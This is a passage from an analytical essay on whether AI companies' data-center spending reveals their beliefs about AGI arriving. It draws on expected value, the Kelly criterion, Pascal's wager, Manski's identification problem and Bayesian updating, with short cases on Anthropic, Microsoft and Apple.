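The floor may also cover only part of a budget. Suppose the first $150 billion would pay for itself through ordinary business, while the last $50 billion would earn nothing unless the firm won the $20 trillion prize. A board that saw no chance of AGI would spend only the $150 billion. If every dollar adds equally to the firm's chance of leading, the last $50 billion adds five percentage points, which are worth $1 trillion if AGI arrives. The board would therefore need an arrival probability of at least 5% to spend it, the same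 as in the original example with no floor. The lower figure of 1.25% applies only if the firm must choose between spending the full $200 billion and spending nothing, and a company with a thriving cloud business doesn't face that choice.

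## Where expected value stops being a good guide: bankruptcy and tiny probabilities

According to step 4 of the argument, firms should maximize expected value. A firm that followed this rule strictly would accept almost certain bankruptcy if the prize were large enough. Dario Amodei, who thinks extremely capable AI is probably close, has explained at length why Anthropic won't do that.

### Why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power

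In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave about even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years and at least 90% within ten. The phrase refers to AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as an office worker does, which is a higher bar than AGI.

Anthropic was nevertheless spending less than some of its rivals. It had promised $50 billion for American data centers, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

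Patel didn't see how the forecast and the budget fit together. He argued that AI that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would have a market worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected it soon should want the largest data center it could get. Spending less, he said, would make more sense for someone who expected slower progress. He was treating a modest budget as evidence of modest expectations, the reverse of inferring high expectations from heavy spending.

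Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. If it ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

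That may be too pessimistic, since a company with $800 billion in revenue could perhaps borrow the rest or resell some of its capacity. But Amodei also considered larger errors. Revenue would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the bill, if it grew fivefold each year, and only $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. In either case, other AI companies would probably have spare capacity too, so Anthropic would struggle to find buyers for its own.

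Revenue could be late even if the technology arrived on time. Amodei thought the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the AI, or conceivably five. Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, people would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, and health workers are still trying to get polio vaccine to the most remote places after more than 50 years.

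Patel objected that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for slow customers, because it could start its own companies or work on better AI. Amodei then asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

He also thinks training has diminishing returns, because each further improvement requires multiplying the computing power again. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of computing a year and uses half of it for training. Raising that share to 70% would cost $20 billion and give it 1.4 times as much training, but the model would be only slightly better. The company might gain more by spending the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

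Anthropic hasn't divided its computing so evenly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on running models for customers. This suggests that Anthropic still found extra research well worth paying for, which is consistent with Amodei's claim about diminishing returns beyond $50 billion a year.

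### Caution that expected value can explain

A firm can share Amodei's fear of bankruptcy and still maximize expected value, because a bankrupt firm can't collect the prize. Let s be the chance that the firm survives until AGI pays off, and let q be its chance of leading if it does survive. The expected profit is then

p × q × s × V − C.

More spending can raise q and lower s. Suppose a lab could spend $200 billion, with a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of leading if it does. Spending $400 billion instead would raise its chance of leading if it survives to 30%, but cut its chance of surviving to 50%. If AGI arrives, the cheaper plan gives the lab an 18% chance of the prize, and the more expensive plan gives it 15%. A lab that cared only about expected profit would choose the cheaper plan, even if it was certain that AGI was coming.

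Anthropic's planning rule seems more cautious than that. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. An expected-value calculation would also weigh those better outcomes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that at the same event he spoke of a "real dilemma" over building early without knowing how fast AI's economic value would grow.

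Anthropic's revenue has since grown even faster than tenfold a year. EconoTimes puts it at $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn puts the first half at $16.28 billion, so third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Tenfold growth from January would have given a rate of about $42 billion by mid-August. In hindsight, Anthropic could have afforded to order more.

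Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments now come to $900.9 billion through 2045, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The total due should reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. That is about an eighth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei refused to buy, but it is still a large risk. Anthropic will owe some of the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, whereas many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

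Amodei told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool. He has an interest in making his rivals look reckless, but if he is right, those companies don't follow step 4 either, and their budgets may not reflect any calculation of the odds.

### "I'd rather go bankrupt"

A poorly sourced remark attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page expresses the opposite attitude: "I'd rather go bankrupt than lose this race." Ground News' *The People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution Are Its Users* lists a repost that quotes it from an unspecified discussion about investing in AI. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had reportedly made similar remarks inside Google, but that is hearsay. Page also stopped running Alphabet in 2019, so even an accurate quotation wouldn't establish how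 the company sets its budget.

Taken literally, the remark makes expected value irrelevant, because someone who would rather be bankrupt than second should stake everything on winning, whether the chance is 50% or 1%. A founder might feel that way for reasons other than money, such as pride or a belief that the wrong company would misuse AGI. The remark is also easy to make at Alphabet, which is so profitable that losing the race would be unlikely to bankrupt it.

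### The Kelly criterion

Even when a bet has an excellent average return, staking too much on it can ruin nearly everyone who takes it. Suppose a company can make one bet a year, with even odds of getting back four times its stake or nothing. If it stakes everything each time, its average wealth doubles each year, reaching 1,024 times the starting amount after ten years. But it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding bankruptcy over that time. If it stakes a third of its wealth each year, a win doubles its wealth and a loss costs it a third. Five wins and five losses would leave it with about 4.2 times its starting wealth.

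John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the best stake for bets of this kind in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Let P be the chance of winning, b the net payout per dollar, and f the fraction of its wealth that the company stakes. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f × b, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets these factors multiply together, so the company should maximize the average of their logarithms:

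G = P × ln(1 + f × b) + (1 − P) × ln(1 − f).

G is highest where a slightly larger stake would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

P × b ÷ (1 + f × b) = (1 − P) ÷ (1 − f).

Solving for f gives the Kelly criterion,

f = P − (1 − P) ÷ b.

In the example, P is 50% and b is 3, so the best stake is one-third of wealth. A larger payout makes the second term smaller, but the best stake can never exceed P. A company with a 1% chance of winning should therefore never stake more than 1% of its wealth, even for a prize of a quadrillion dollars.

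For a firm in the AGI race, P is p × q, which was 1% in the original example. The table gives the Kelly stake, as a share of wealth, for a firm with a 20% chance of leading and the payout per dollar that a $200 billion outlay would bring.

| Prize | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 trillion | 0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| $40 trillion | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| $100 trillion | 0.8% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
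| $1,000 trillion | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The top left figure is zero because a bet with no expected profit isn't worth any risk. In the next column, the firm expects to double its money, but it should still stake only about 1% of its wealth. To stake $200 billion on those terms, it would have to be worth nearly $20 trillion.

Sergey, who put an investor's chance of profiting from AGI at 2%, asked how much of your own money you would put into such a bet, even if its expected value was very positive. Under the Kelly criterion, you would bet at most 2% of your money.

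### Current spending as a share of company value

No company is worth close to $20 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Apple first at $5.1 trillion and Microsoft at $3.8 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on November 19. Amazon's value passed $3 trillion in August, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters $3 Trillion Club as AI, Cloud Growth Power Rally* (2026).

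The next table compares these values with a year of spending. For Amazon and Microsoft, spending is the 2026 capex guidance listed by Fitzgerald. For Anthropic, it is the commitments due in the 12 months after September. The last column treats all of this spending as a bet on AGI and gives the lowest probability of AGI arriving at which the Kelly criterion could permit the bet, assuming the firm has a 20% chance of leading and the prize is unlimited.

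| Company | Year of spending | Share of market value | Lowest arrival probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 7.3% | 37% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 4.5% | 22% |
| Anthropic | $70.7 billion | 4.0% | 20% |

These probabilities are well above the 5% needed to break even in the original example. They would be even higher if the companies had to spend for several years before learning whether the investment had paid off. Three years of spending at Microsoft's present rate would put more than 13% of its value at risk. A firm with a 20% chance of leading could justify that only if it thought the chance of AGI was at least 67%.

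Market value also overstates how much a company can afford to lose, because part of it reflects hopes for AI and would disappear if those hopes faded. This matters most for Anthropic, which has no search engine or online shop to support it if its AI business fails.

But most of the hyperscalers' spending isn't a pure bet on AGI. If revenue from ordinary customers recovered three-quarters of it, as in the earlier $150 billion example, Amazon would be risking about 1.8% of its value and Microsoft 1.1%. The lowest probability of AGI arriving that would justify the spending would then fall to about 9% for Amazon and 6% for Microsoft. So a company with a strong cloud business could make a bet of this size without being very confident that AGI will arrive.

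### Whose wealth is at risk

The Kelly criterion is less restrictive for a shareholder who owns many companies. If someone keeps 5% of their savings in Microsoft shares, a year of its capex puts less than 0.25% of those savings at risk. Someone who owned all five firms in the earlier example could stake up to 5% of their wealth, instead of 1%, because they wouldn't have to pick the winner. Limited liability protects shareholders further, though lenders charge for it.

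Such shareholders might want each company to maximize expected value and leave it to them to spread the risk. This standard idea in finance is the best defense of step 4. The defense is weaker if an AI crash would pull down most of their other shares.

The people who set the budgets are in a different position, because an executive may have most of their wealth and reputation tied up in one company. At Anthropic, outside shareholders couldn't easily insist on a riskier strategy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of others it affects. A board with those duties may have good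 reason to give up some expected profit to keep the company in business.

Economists have also disputed whether everyone should follow the Kelly criterion. It gives the highest growth over a long series of bets, but Paul Samuelson argued that this doesn't make it best for people with a different attitude to risk. Someone who gets as much satisfaction from the second billion dollars as from the first should still maximize expected value. There may also be only one race to AGI, so a firm can't count on many more chances to win back its losses.

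Still, a company that survives will have other opportunities, even if none is as large as AGI. The criterion is a useful warning about the size of a bet. For a company with $4 trillion, a 1% chance of $40 trillion may be well worth $40 billion. Spending the whole $4 trillion on that chance would be a terrible decision, because the expected payoff is only $400 billion. It would be reckless even if the payoff grew in proportion to the stake, because the company would have a 99% chance of losing everything.

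### Pascal's wager

A different problem arises if someone defends the spending by assuming an ever larger prize. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because the possible reward was infinite, so even a small chance of it outweighed any finite loss. The break-even condition allows the same kind of argument, because for any outlay and any p above zero, however small, some value of V is large enough to justify the spending.

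Sergey describes a version of this reasoning among AI enthusiasts, who think AGI might be worth a quadrillion dollars, or ten, so any amount of investment that produced it would be worthwhile. For a firm with a 20% chance of leading, a $10 quadrillion prize would justify spending $200 billion even if AGI had only a 0.01% chance of arriving. If the prize were 100 times larger, a one-in-a-million chance of arrival would be enough.

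This argument would justify almost anything. A company that hoped to abolish aging or mine asteroids could also claim a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and so could an inventor with an eccentric plan for AGI and no data center. A company could even defend staying out of the race by arguing that governments might one day entrust AGI to the only firm that hadn't rushed. Denis Diderot objected to Pascal's wager on similar grounds, remarking that an imam could reason the same way.

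Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows how someone could exploit a person who decides by expected value. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, but the offer is still worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

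Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable, but that protects him only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promises grow. Similarly, if a founder raising money answers every doubt about the odds by doubling the estimated market, investors should ask whether the larger market is less than half as likely.

### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise they could give up everything they have for prizes they will almost certainly never win. Monton thinks people can reasonably differ about where to set the threshold, and sets his own at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because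 men of that age didn't worry about dying that day.

Any cutoff for ignoring small probabilities can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. A 1% chance of winning the AGI race in the next ten years is about a 0.002% chance of winning in any particular week. A firm following Buffon's rule would ignore every one of those weeks, and so ignore the whole prize. To avoid this, the firm needs a principled way to decide which outcomes to group together.

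Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) describe a deeper problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives 100 years, again with 99.9% of the previous chance. Each trade seems good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for an almost inconceivably long life, with less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and dies that night.

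The person can avoid this result by refusing one of the trades, but that means turning down a tenfold gain because of a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it permits this refusal and "reckless" if it endorses the final ticket. The only other way to avoid the result is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three unattractive features.

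Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a modest outcome that is guaranteed. Wilkinson argues that people who reject this view, known as fanaticism, face even stranger consequences. For example, their judgment about which of two options is better may have to depend on how well life went in some ancient civilization, even though neither option could affect it.

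These arguments are about how good outcomes are overall, and they are weaker when applied to a company's profits. A person might reasonably think that ten times as many happy years is always much better. But shareholders who already have quadrillions can't get ten times as much use out of ten times as much money, because there is a limit to what they could buy. So a company can stop giving weight to additional trillions at some point without having to accept a very strange conclusion.

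### Chances of 1% to 10%

People who defend AI spending at low odds usually have in mind a 1% to 10% chance of winning a prize with some upper limit, which is much less extreme than Pascal's wager. A 1% chance is 100 times larger than Buffon's threshold. Drug companies routinely invest at odds in this range.

The prize can't grow without limit either. At a discount rate of 10%, a prize of $10 quadrillion would mean a profit of $1 quadrillion a year, several times what the world now produces. Anyone who needs a prize much larger than $20 trillion to justify the investment should explain where the money would come from.

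Probabilities can be hard to estimate reliably long before they are absurdly small. If a board puts its chance of winning at 50%, the true chance can be at most twice that, and the board will usually have some evidence for its estimate. A board that puts its chance at 1% may have little basis for preferring that figure to 0.1%. If the true figure is 0.1%, the prize would have to be worth $200 trillion, rather than $20 trillion, to justify spending $200 billion. The firms that most overestimate their chances are also the most likely to invest, so the estimates behind actual investments will tend to be too high.

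## Why the same spending fits many probabilities

A company could spend the same $200 billion in a year because its board sees a small chance of an enormous prize, a good chance of a smaller one, or plenty of paying customers. Anyone who infers a belief in AGI from the spending has to rule out the other explanations, and two well-developed arguments of this kind rule them out too quickly.

### Cahn's market-implied probability

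David Cahn, the Sequoia investor who has blamed overbuilding on rivalry among the cloud companies, also argued in 2025 that nothing short of AGI could justify the AI investments proposed for the coming decade. His *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* responded to talk of AI data centers that would need 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. OpenAI's revenue was then running at more than $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion.

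Cahn asked readers to imagine a "market-implied AGI probability" based on total data center spending and a "science-implied" probability based on scientists' reasoning. Cahn thought the two were moving apart because spending was rising while well-known researchers were pushing back their predicted dates for AGI. Andrej Karpathy, for example, had forecast "a decade of agents."

The essay gives no formula or number for either probability. Cahn also doesn't think the market is right, and worries that investors now need a deus ex machina, a plot device in which an unexpected intervention solves an unsolvable problem. So the essay uses the spending only to infer what investors must believe.

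The key step in the argument concerns three companies that Cahn describes as going all in: Oracle, Meta and the neocloud CoreWeave. Given the scale of their investments, Cahn writes, "the only objective that can explain this strategy is AGI." Cahn considers one alternative, that companies are stockpiling computing power because it will be valuable whatever happens, but doubts it because chips lose value so fast. The essay omits two others. A company might think AGI unlikely but want a chance at the prize, or it might fear losing cloud customers, which is Cahn's own explanation elsewhere.

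Cahn exempts Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be focused on selling existing AI. The two expect to spend $390 billion in 2026, more than half of the total for the four largest spenders. If Cahn's classification still holds, belief in AGI isn't needed to explain most of that total.

A commenter on Cahn's essay argued that AI agents well short of AGI could be worth trillions. If they cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raised its $110 trillion output by 3%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year. The companies selling the AI would keep only part of that, but even a tenth would be nearly $400 billion. Revenue has also grown much faster than one would expect from the essay. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of about $5 billion to about $68 billion in roughly a year.

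### The $667 billion a year

In July 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong made a similar argument with much more arithmetic. The five hyperscalers are buying about $2.45 trillion of equipment between 2024 and 2027. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, about $1.67 trillion of that value will be left when the buying ends. The owners then have to earn enough each year to cover the 25% loss and give shareholders a 15% return:

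(0.25 + 0.15) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $667 billion.

This is income after running costs but before depreciation. Covering the loss of value alone would take $417 billion. With a required return of 8% and equipment that loses only 15% of its value a year, the total is still $480 billion to $500 billion.

The contributor then asks where the money could come from. AI could help with work for which Americans earn $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of all US wages. If sellers of AI keep a third of what their customers save, customers would have to save $2 trillion a year, or 24% of those wages. A third is generous compared with the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated for past innovations. At that share, customers would have to save about $30 trillion a year, several times the wages in question.

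On this view, competition will eliminate the leading AI companies' profits unless AGI arrives while they are still ahead of cheap open-weight models, or governments ban those models. Competition did the same to people who invested in fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, even though they were right about the internet. The contributor concludes that the companies probably expect AGI soon, since their finance departments can make the same calculation.

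The arithmetic is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The $667 billion is what the companies need on average across all the outcomes they consider possible. They don't have to think that the outcomes in which they earn that much are likely. If H is their annual income with AGI and L is their income without it, they need

p × H + (1 − p) × L = $667 billion,

which gives

p = ($667 billion − L) ÷ (H − L).

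| Yearly income without AGI | Needed p if AGI brings $1 trillion a year | If it brings $2 trillion | If it brings $5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 33% | 13% |
| $222 billion | 57% | 25% | 9% |
| $445 billion | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| $600 billion | 17% | 5% | 1.5% |

By the earlier rough estimate from Alphabet's accounts, ordinary demand could justify between two-thirds and all of a year's spending. If every hyperscaler earned two-thirds of its required income from ordinary demand, the total would be $445 billion. A 14% chance of earning $2 trillion a year instead would then be enough to justify the spending.

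The contributor accepts that a long shot can be worth taking, but argues that only OpenAI and Anthropic might stake everything on a chance of owning the future. The hyperscalers, in this view, would never agree to be left with the losses. It seems more natural to expect the hyperscalers to be more willing to gamble. A year of spending is a few percent of a hyperscaler's value, whereas a frontier lab can go bankrupt, which is why Anthropic holds back. The contributor also mentions, but doesn't pursue, the possibility that the companies all know someone will lose and hope it won't be them. This is the contest described earlier, and it doesn't require anyone to think AGI is likely.

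### What choices can't separate

Economists call this an identification problem. A quantity is identified if the data and the assumptions you are willing to defend determine its value. For example, the width of a rectangle isn't identified if all you know is that its area is 12.

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) explains why people's choices alone don't identify their beliefs. Choices depend on both what people want and what they expect to happen, so many combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

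Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three want as much as possible for themselves, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ in how likely they think the other player is to accept a low offer. With $100 to divide, their best offers are:

| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
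| --- | --- | --- |
| An even chance at $0, rising to certain at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| No chance at $0, rising to certain at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| No chance at $0, rising to certain only at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. They offer half because they are afraid of being turned down.

The experimenters had assumed something about beliefs and inferred a preference. People who infer a belief in AGI from AI budgets work in the other direction, assuming they know what the companies stand to gain and inferring a probability. Either way, a mistaken assumption produces a mistaken conclusion. Manski found an example in research on education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

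Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents for the percent chance that they will lose their jobs or become victims of crime. Economists can combine the answers with data on what people do. A similar survey of the executives and directors who approve AI budgets would be very useful, especially if confidential. Outsiders mostly have interviews and earnings calls, where executives are also speaking to shareholders, customers and regulators.

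Manski also doubts the common assumption that people's expectations are objectively correct. People forming expectations face the same problems as the economists who study them, and economists often disagree. A board sees unreleased models, but it still has to guess how much they will improve and what customers will pay. Even if an outsider could infer the board's exact arrival probability from its budget, that probability might be badly wrong.

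### Reading the contest formula backwards

In the lottery contest with five equal firms, each firm's best budget is 16% of p × V, the expected prize. If each spends $160 billion, the expected prize must be $1 trillion. All of these combinations produce it:

| Arrival probability | Prize |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | $100 trillion |
| 5% | $20 trillion |
| 10% | $10 trillion |
| 50% | $2 trillion |
| 100% | $1 trillion |

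Five firms that put the probability of AGI at 5% would spend exactly as much as five that put it at 50%, provided the first group expects a prize ten times as large. An observer couldn't necessarily tell the two groups apart by watching their spending for longer. If a new tax took half of the prize, both groups would halve their budgets, because spending depends only on the product of the probability p and the prize V.

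A large increase in spending is a little more informative, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose a firm triples its AGI budget while its view of the prize and its position in the contest stay the same. The probability it assigns to AGI arriving must have tripled, so that probability can't have started above one-third. With real companies, though, cloud demand and estimates of the prize have probably changed too.

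The expected prize, which is the arrival probability times V, is itself uncertain. If extra spending affected the result less than in a lottery, with r = 0.5, budgets of $160 billion would imply an expected prize of $2 trillion. In a lottery where ordinary customers would pay for half of each budget, only the other $80 billion would be a bet on AGI, and the expected prize would be $500 billion. With V at $20 trillion, the arrival probability would be 10% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

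Spending implies a minimum p only if V has an upper limit. If no board could believe in a prize above $20 trillion, an expected prize of $1 trillion requires a p of at least 5%. If boards might believe in $100 trillion, the minimum is 1%. At the usual 10% discount rate, a prize of $100 trillion would mean a profit of $10 trillion a year, about 9% of world output, which is hard to picture but not absurd. With no upper limit, p could be anything above zero. The limit depends on the largest prize the board might believe in, so an outsider who is sure that $100 trillion is fantasy can't use a lower limit unless the board agrees.

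The LessWrong contributor's figures suggest a tighter limit. If AI did all of the $8.46 trillion of American work it can now help with, and sellers kept a third, they would earn $2.8 trillion a year. With no other income, the companies would need a p of at least 24% to reach $667 billion on average. With $445 billion from ordinary business, they would need about 9%. Both probabilities are fairly substantial, but the limit leaves out the rest of the world and the many more kinds of work AGI could do, so I wouldn't expect a board that took AGI seriously to accept it.

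These minimums assume that the firm at least expects to break even. They don't apply to an executive who copies competitors without doing the calculation, or who would rather go bankrupt than lose.

### How far the spending should move an outsider

Many combinations of p and V may fit the spending, but they need not be equally plausible, so an outsider can still learn something from it. How much the outsider can learn depends on how likely a company that doubts it will succeed is to spend on this scale, as the invented example at the start showed.

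Suppose an outsider initially gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's leaders think AGI is likely soon. If such leaders are 90% likely to spend on the present scale and other leaders are 10% likely to, seeing the spending multiplies the outsider's odds by 9, to 9 to 4, or 69%.

If convex payoffs also give doubtful leaders good reason to spend, their chance of spending might rise from 10% to 70%. Seeing the spending would then multiply the outsider's odds by only 9/7, bringing the outsider's probability to 24%.

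| Chance that doubtful leaders would spend this much | Result from a 20% starting point | Result from a 50% starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 40% | 36% | 69% |
| 70% | 24% | 56% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% |

The argument from convex payoffs matters even if it is uncertain. An outsider who thinks there is an even chance that it describes how boards behave should average the 10% and the 70% to get 40%, which lowers the result from 69% to 36%.

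It also matters whether the companies decide independently. Suppose the leaders of four companies share one view of AGI, and all four spend heavily. If each decision were a separate signal with the weaker ratio of 9/7, the four together would raise the outsider's probability from 20% to 41%. But a company that builds because its rivals are building adds little evidence beyond their decisions.

The same reasoning applies when a company declines to spend. In the first version of the example, the outsider should then lower their estimate from 20% to about 3%. In the second, many doubtful companies spend and some don't, so the outsider should lower it only to about 8%. Someone who thinks the AI boom is weak evidence of what executives believe should therefore be careful about treating a bust as strong evidence.

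None of these likelihoods comes from data. A few large companies give some idea of what they might be.

### Microsoft

Satya Nadella spent much of 2025 playing down AGI while Microsoft quickly built data centers. In February he dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI and wanted to see economic growth instead, as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*. In November he gave a longer interview to Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. By then, according to Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's capex had roughly tripled in two years.

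In that interview, which Patel published as *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella said AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that he viewed it as a tool. He hoped it would fit 200 years of industrial change into about 20, and thought superintelligence still needed several breakthroughs.

Patel then asked what a hyperscaler should do if it expected to wait until 2040 for the kind of AI that OpenAI's Sam Altman expected in three years. Nadella answered that it should treat computing for research as a research and development expense, and let that grow perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years. "The rest is all demand driven," he said. He added that a company could build ahead of demand, but it needed a credible plan for the customers.

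By Nadella's account, a company that expects success to be far off would still spend heavily. This is a reason to put the chance that doubters spend heavily well above 10%, at least for a company with a large cloud business, which makes spending weaker evidence of belief. But Nadella defended the spending by pointing to customers, not to a small chance of an enormous prize, so his account gives little support to the argument from convex payoffs.

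In the interview, Nadella answered a question about a single model that learns every job in the economy and leaves its rivals behind. He agreed that such a model would be "game set match," but he didn't think it would happen, because customers in different industries and countries would use different models. Someone could doubt that one firm would win the whole market and still be sure that AGI was a few years away. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless treated his reply as proof that he had no faith in AGI at all.

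Microsoft also gave up some planned data center sites in late 2024, and its competitors took them. Dylan Patel lowered his forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella said he didn't want to depend on one customer, one generation of chips or one location. A leader who expected AGI very soon might have kept every site, but might also have given some up if they thought OpenAI would keep the profits.

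In June 2026, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* asked whether Microsoft had invested too little, since it committed a smaller share of its cash flow to capex than its peers. Nadella said "Not really," and added that Microsoft was short of capacity and was turning away business from new AI labs.

Nadella's tone has changed gradually since then. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July he wouldn't call the boom a bubble but thought it would end badly unless AI raised economic output. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that in October he said scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data, had worked far better than he would have imagined in 2018.

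Then in November, Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled," slang for someone convinced that AGI matters enormously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's account of the event, where he applied the term only to AGI's effect on the economy and politics. He gave no date or probability. He also said he worried that a single model could become a healthcare company, a bank or anything else, which is much closer to the winner-take-all outcome he had doubted a year earlier.

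Microsoft spent heavily while its chief executive was publicly unenthusiastic about AGI, and it spends more now that he sounds more enthusiastic. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as a company that spends heavily and doesn't believe in AGI. Its budget doesn't show whether his beliefs changed or only what he was willing to say.

### Apple

Apple has stayed out of the building race. Its capex was $12.72 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). In the nine months to June 2026, it spent $6.8 billion, down from $9.5 billion a year earlier. Prior's *Apple's (NASDAQ: AAPL) $9 Billion Capex Bet* (2026) gives a figure of $9 billion in November. Amazon expects to spend about 24 times that in 2026. 智通财经's *AI资本开支狂潮下的“异类”* (2026) finds Apple's spending roughly flat since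 early 2023 and below 5% of its sales.

Apple could afford to spend more. Its operations brought in $117 billion of cash in those nine months, up from $82 billion, and investors valued the company at about $5.1 trillion in November. Apple is therefore good evidence that a giant technology company can choose not to match its rivals' spending without its shareholders abandoning it.

Apple's lower AI spending is poor evidence that its leaders think AGI is unlikely. Apple has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare capacity, so a data center would be worth less to it if AGI never came. Suppose Apple would earn nothing from a $200 billion investment without AGI, and would have a 5% chance of winning a $20 trillion prize if AGI arrived. It would need the probability of AGI to be at least 20% to break even. The cloud company in the earlier example, which would recover at least $150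 billion and had a 20% chance of winning, needed only 1.25%. If both companies thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving, the cloud company should invest and Apple shouldn't.

In the Bayesian version, leaders of a company like Apple might have a 70% chance of staying out of heavy AI investment if they expected AGI soon, and a 90% chance if they doubted it. An outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that Apple's leaders expected AGI soon would then lower that estimate only to 16% after seeing Apple stay out.

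Few companies that use AI heavily build giant data centers. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how deeply 510 large American companies had adopted AI, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. They found no significant correlation between adoption and capital spending, and the technology sector's huge increases in capital spending came from fewer than six firms.

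Apple, however, is not a clear example of a company that uses a lot of AI but leaves others to build it. Since 2023 it has been the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies without the top score for adoption. Yu and colleagues note that many observers see it as behind its peers. Its low spending might reflect doubts about AI, a plan to buy what it needs later, or slowness.

### Meta

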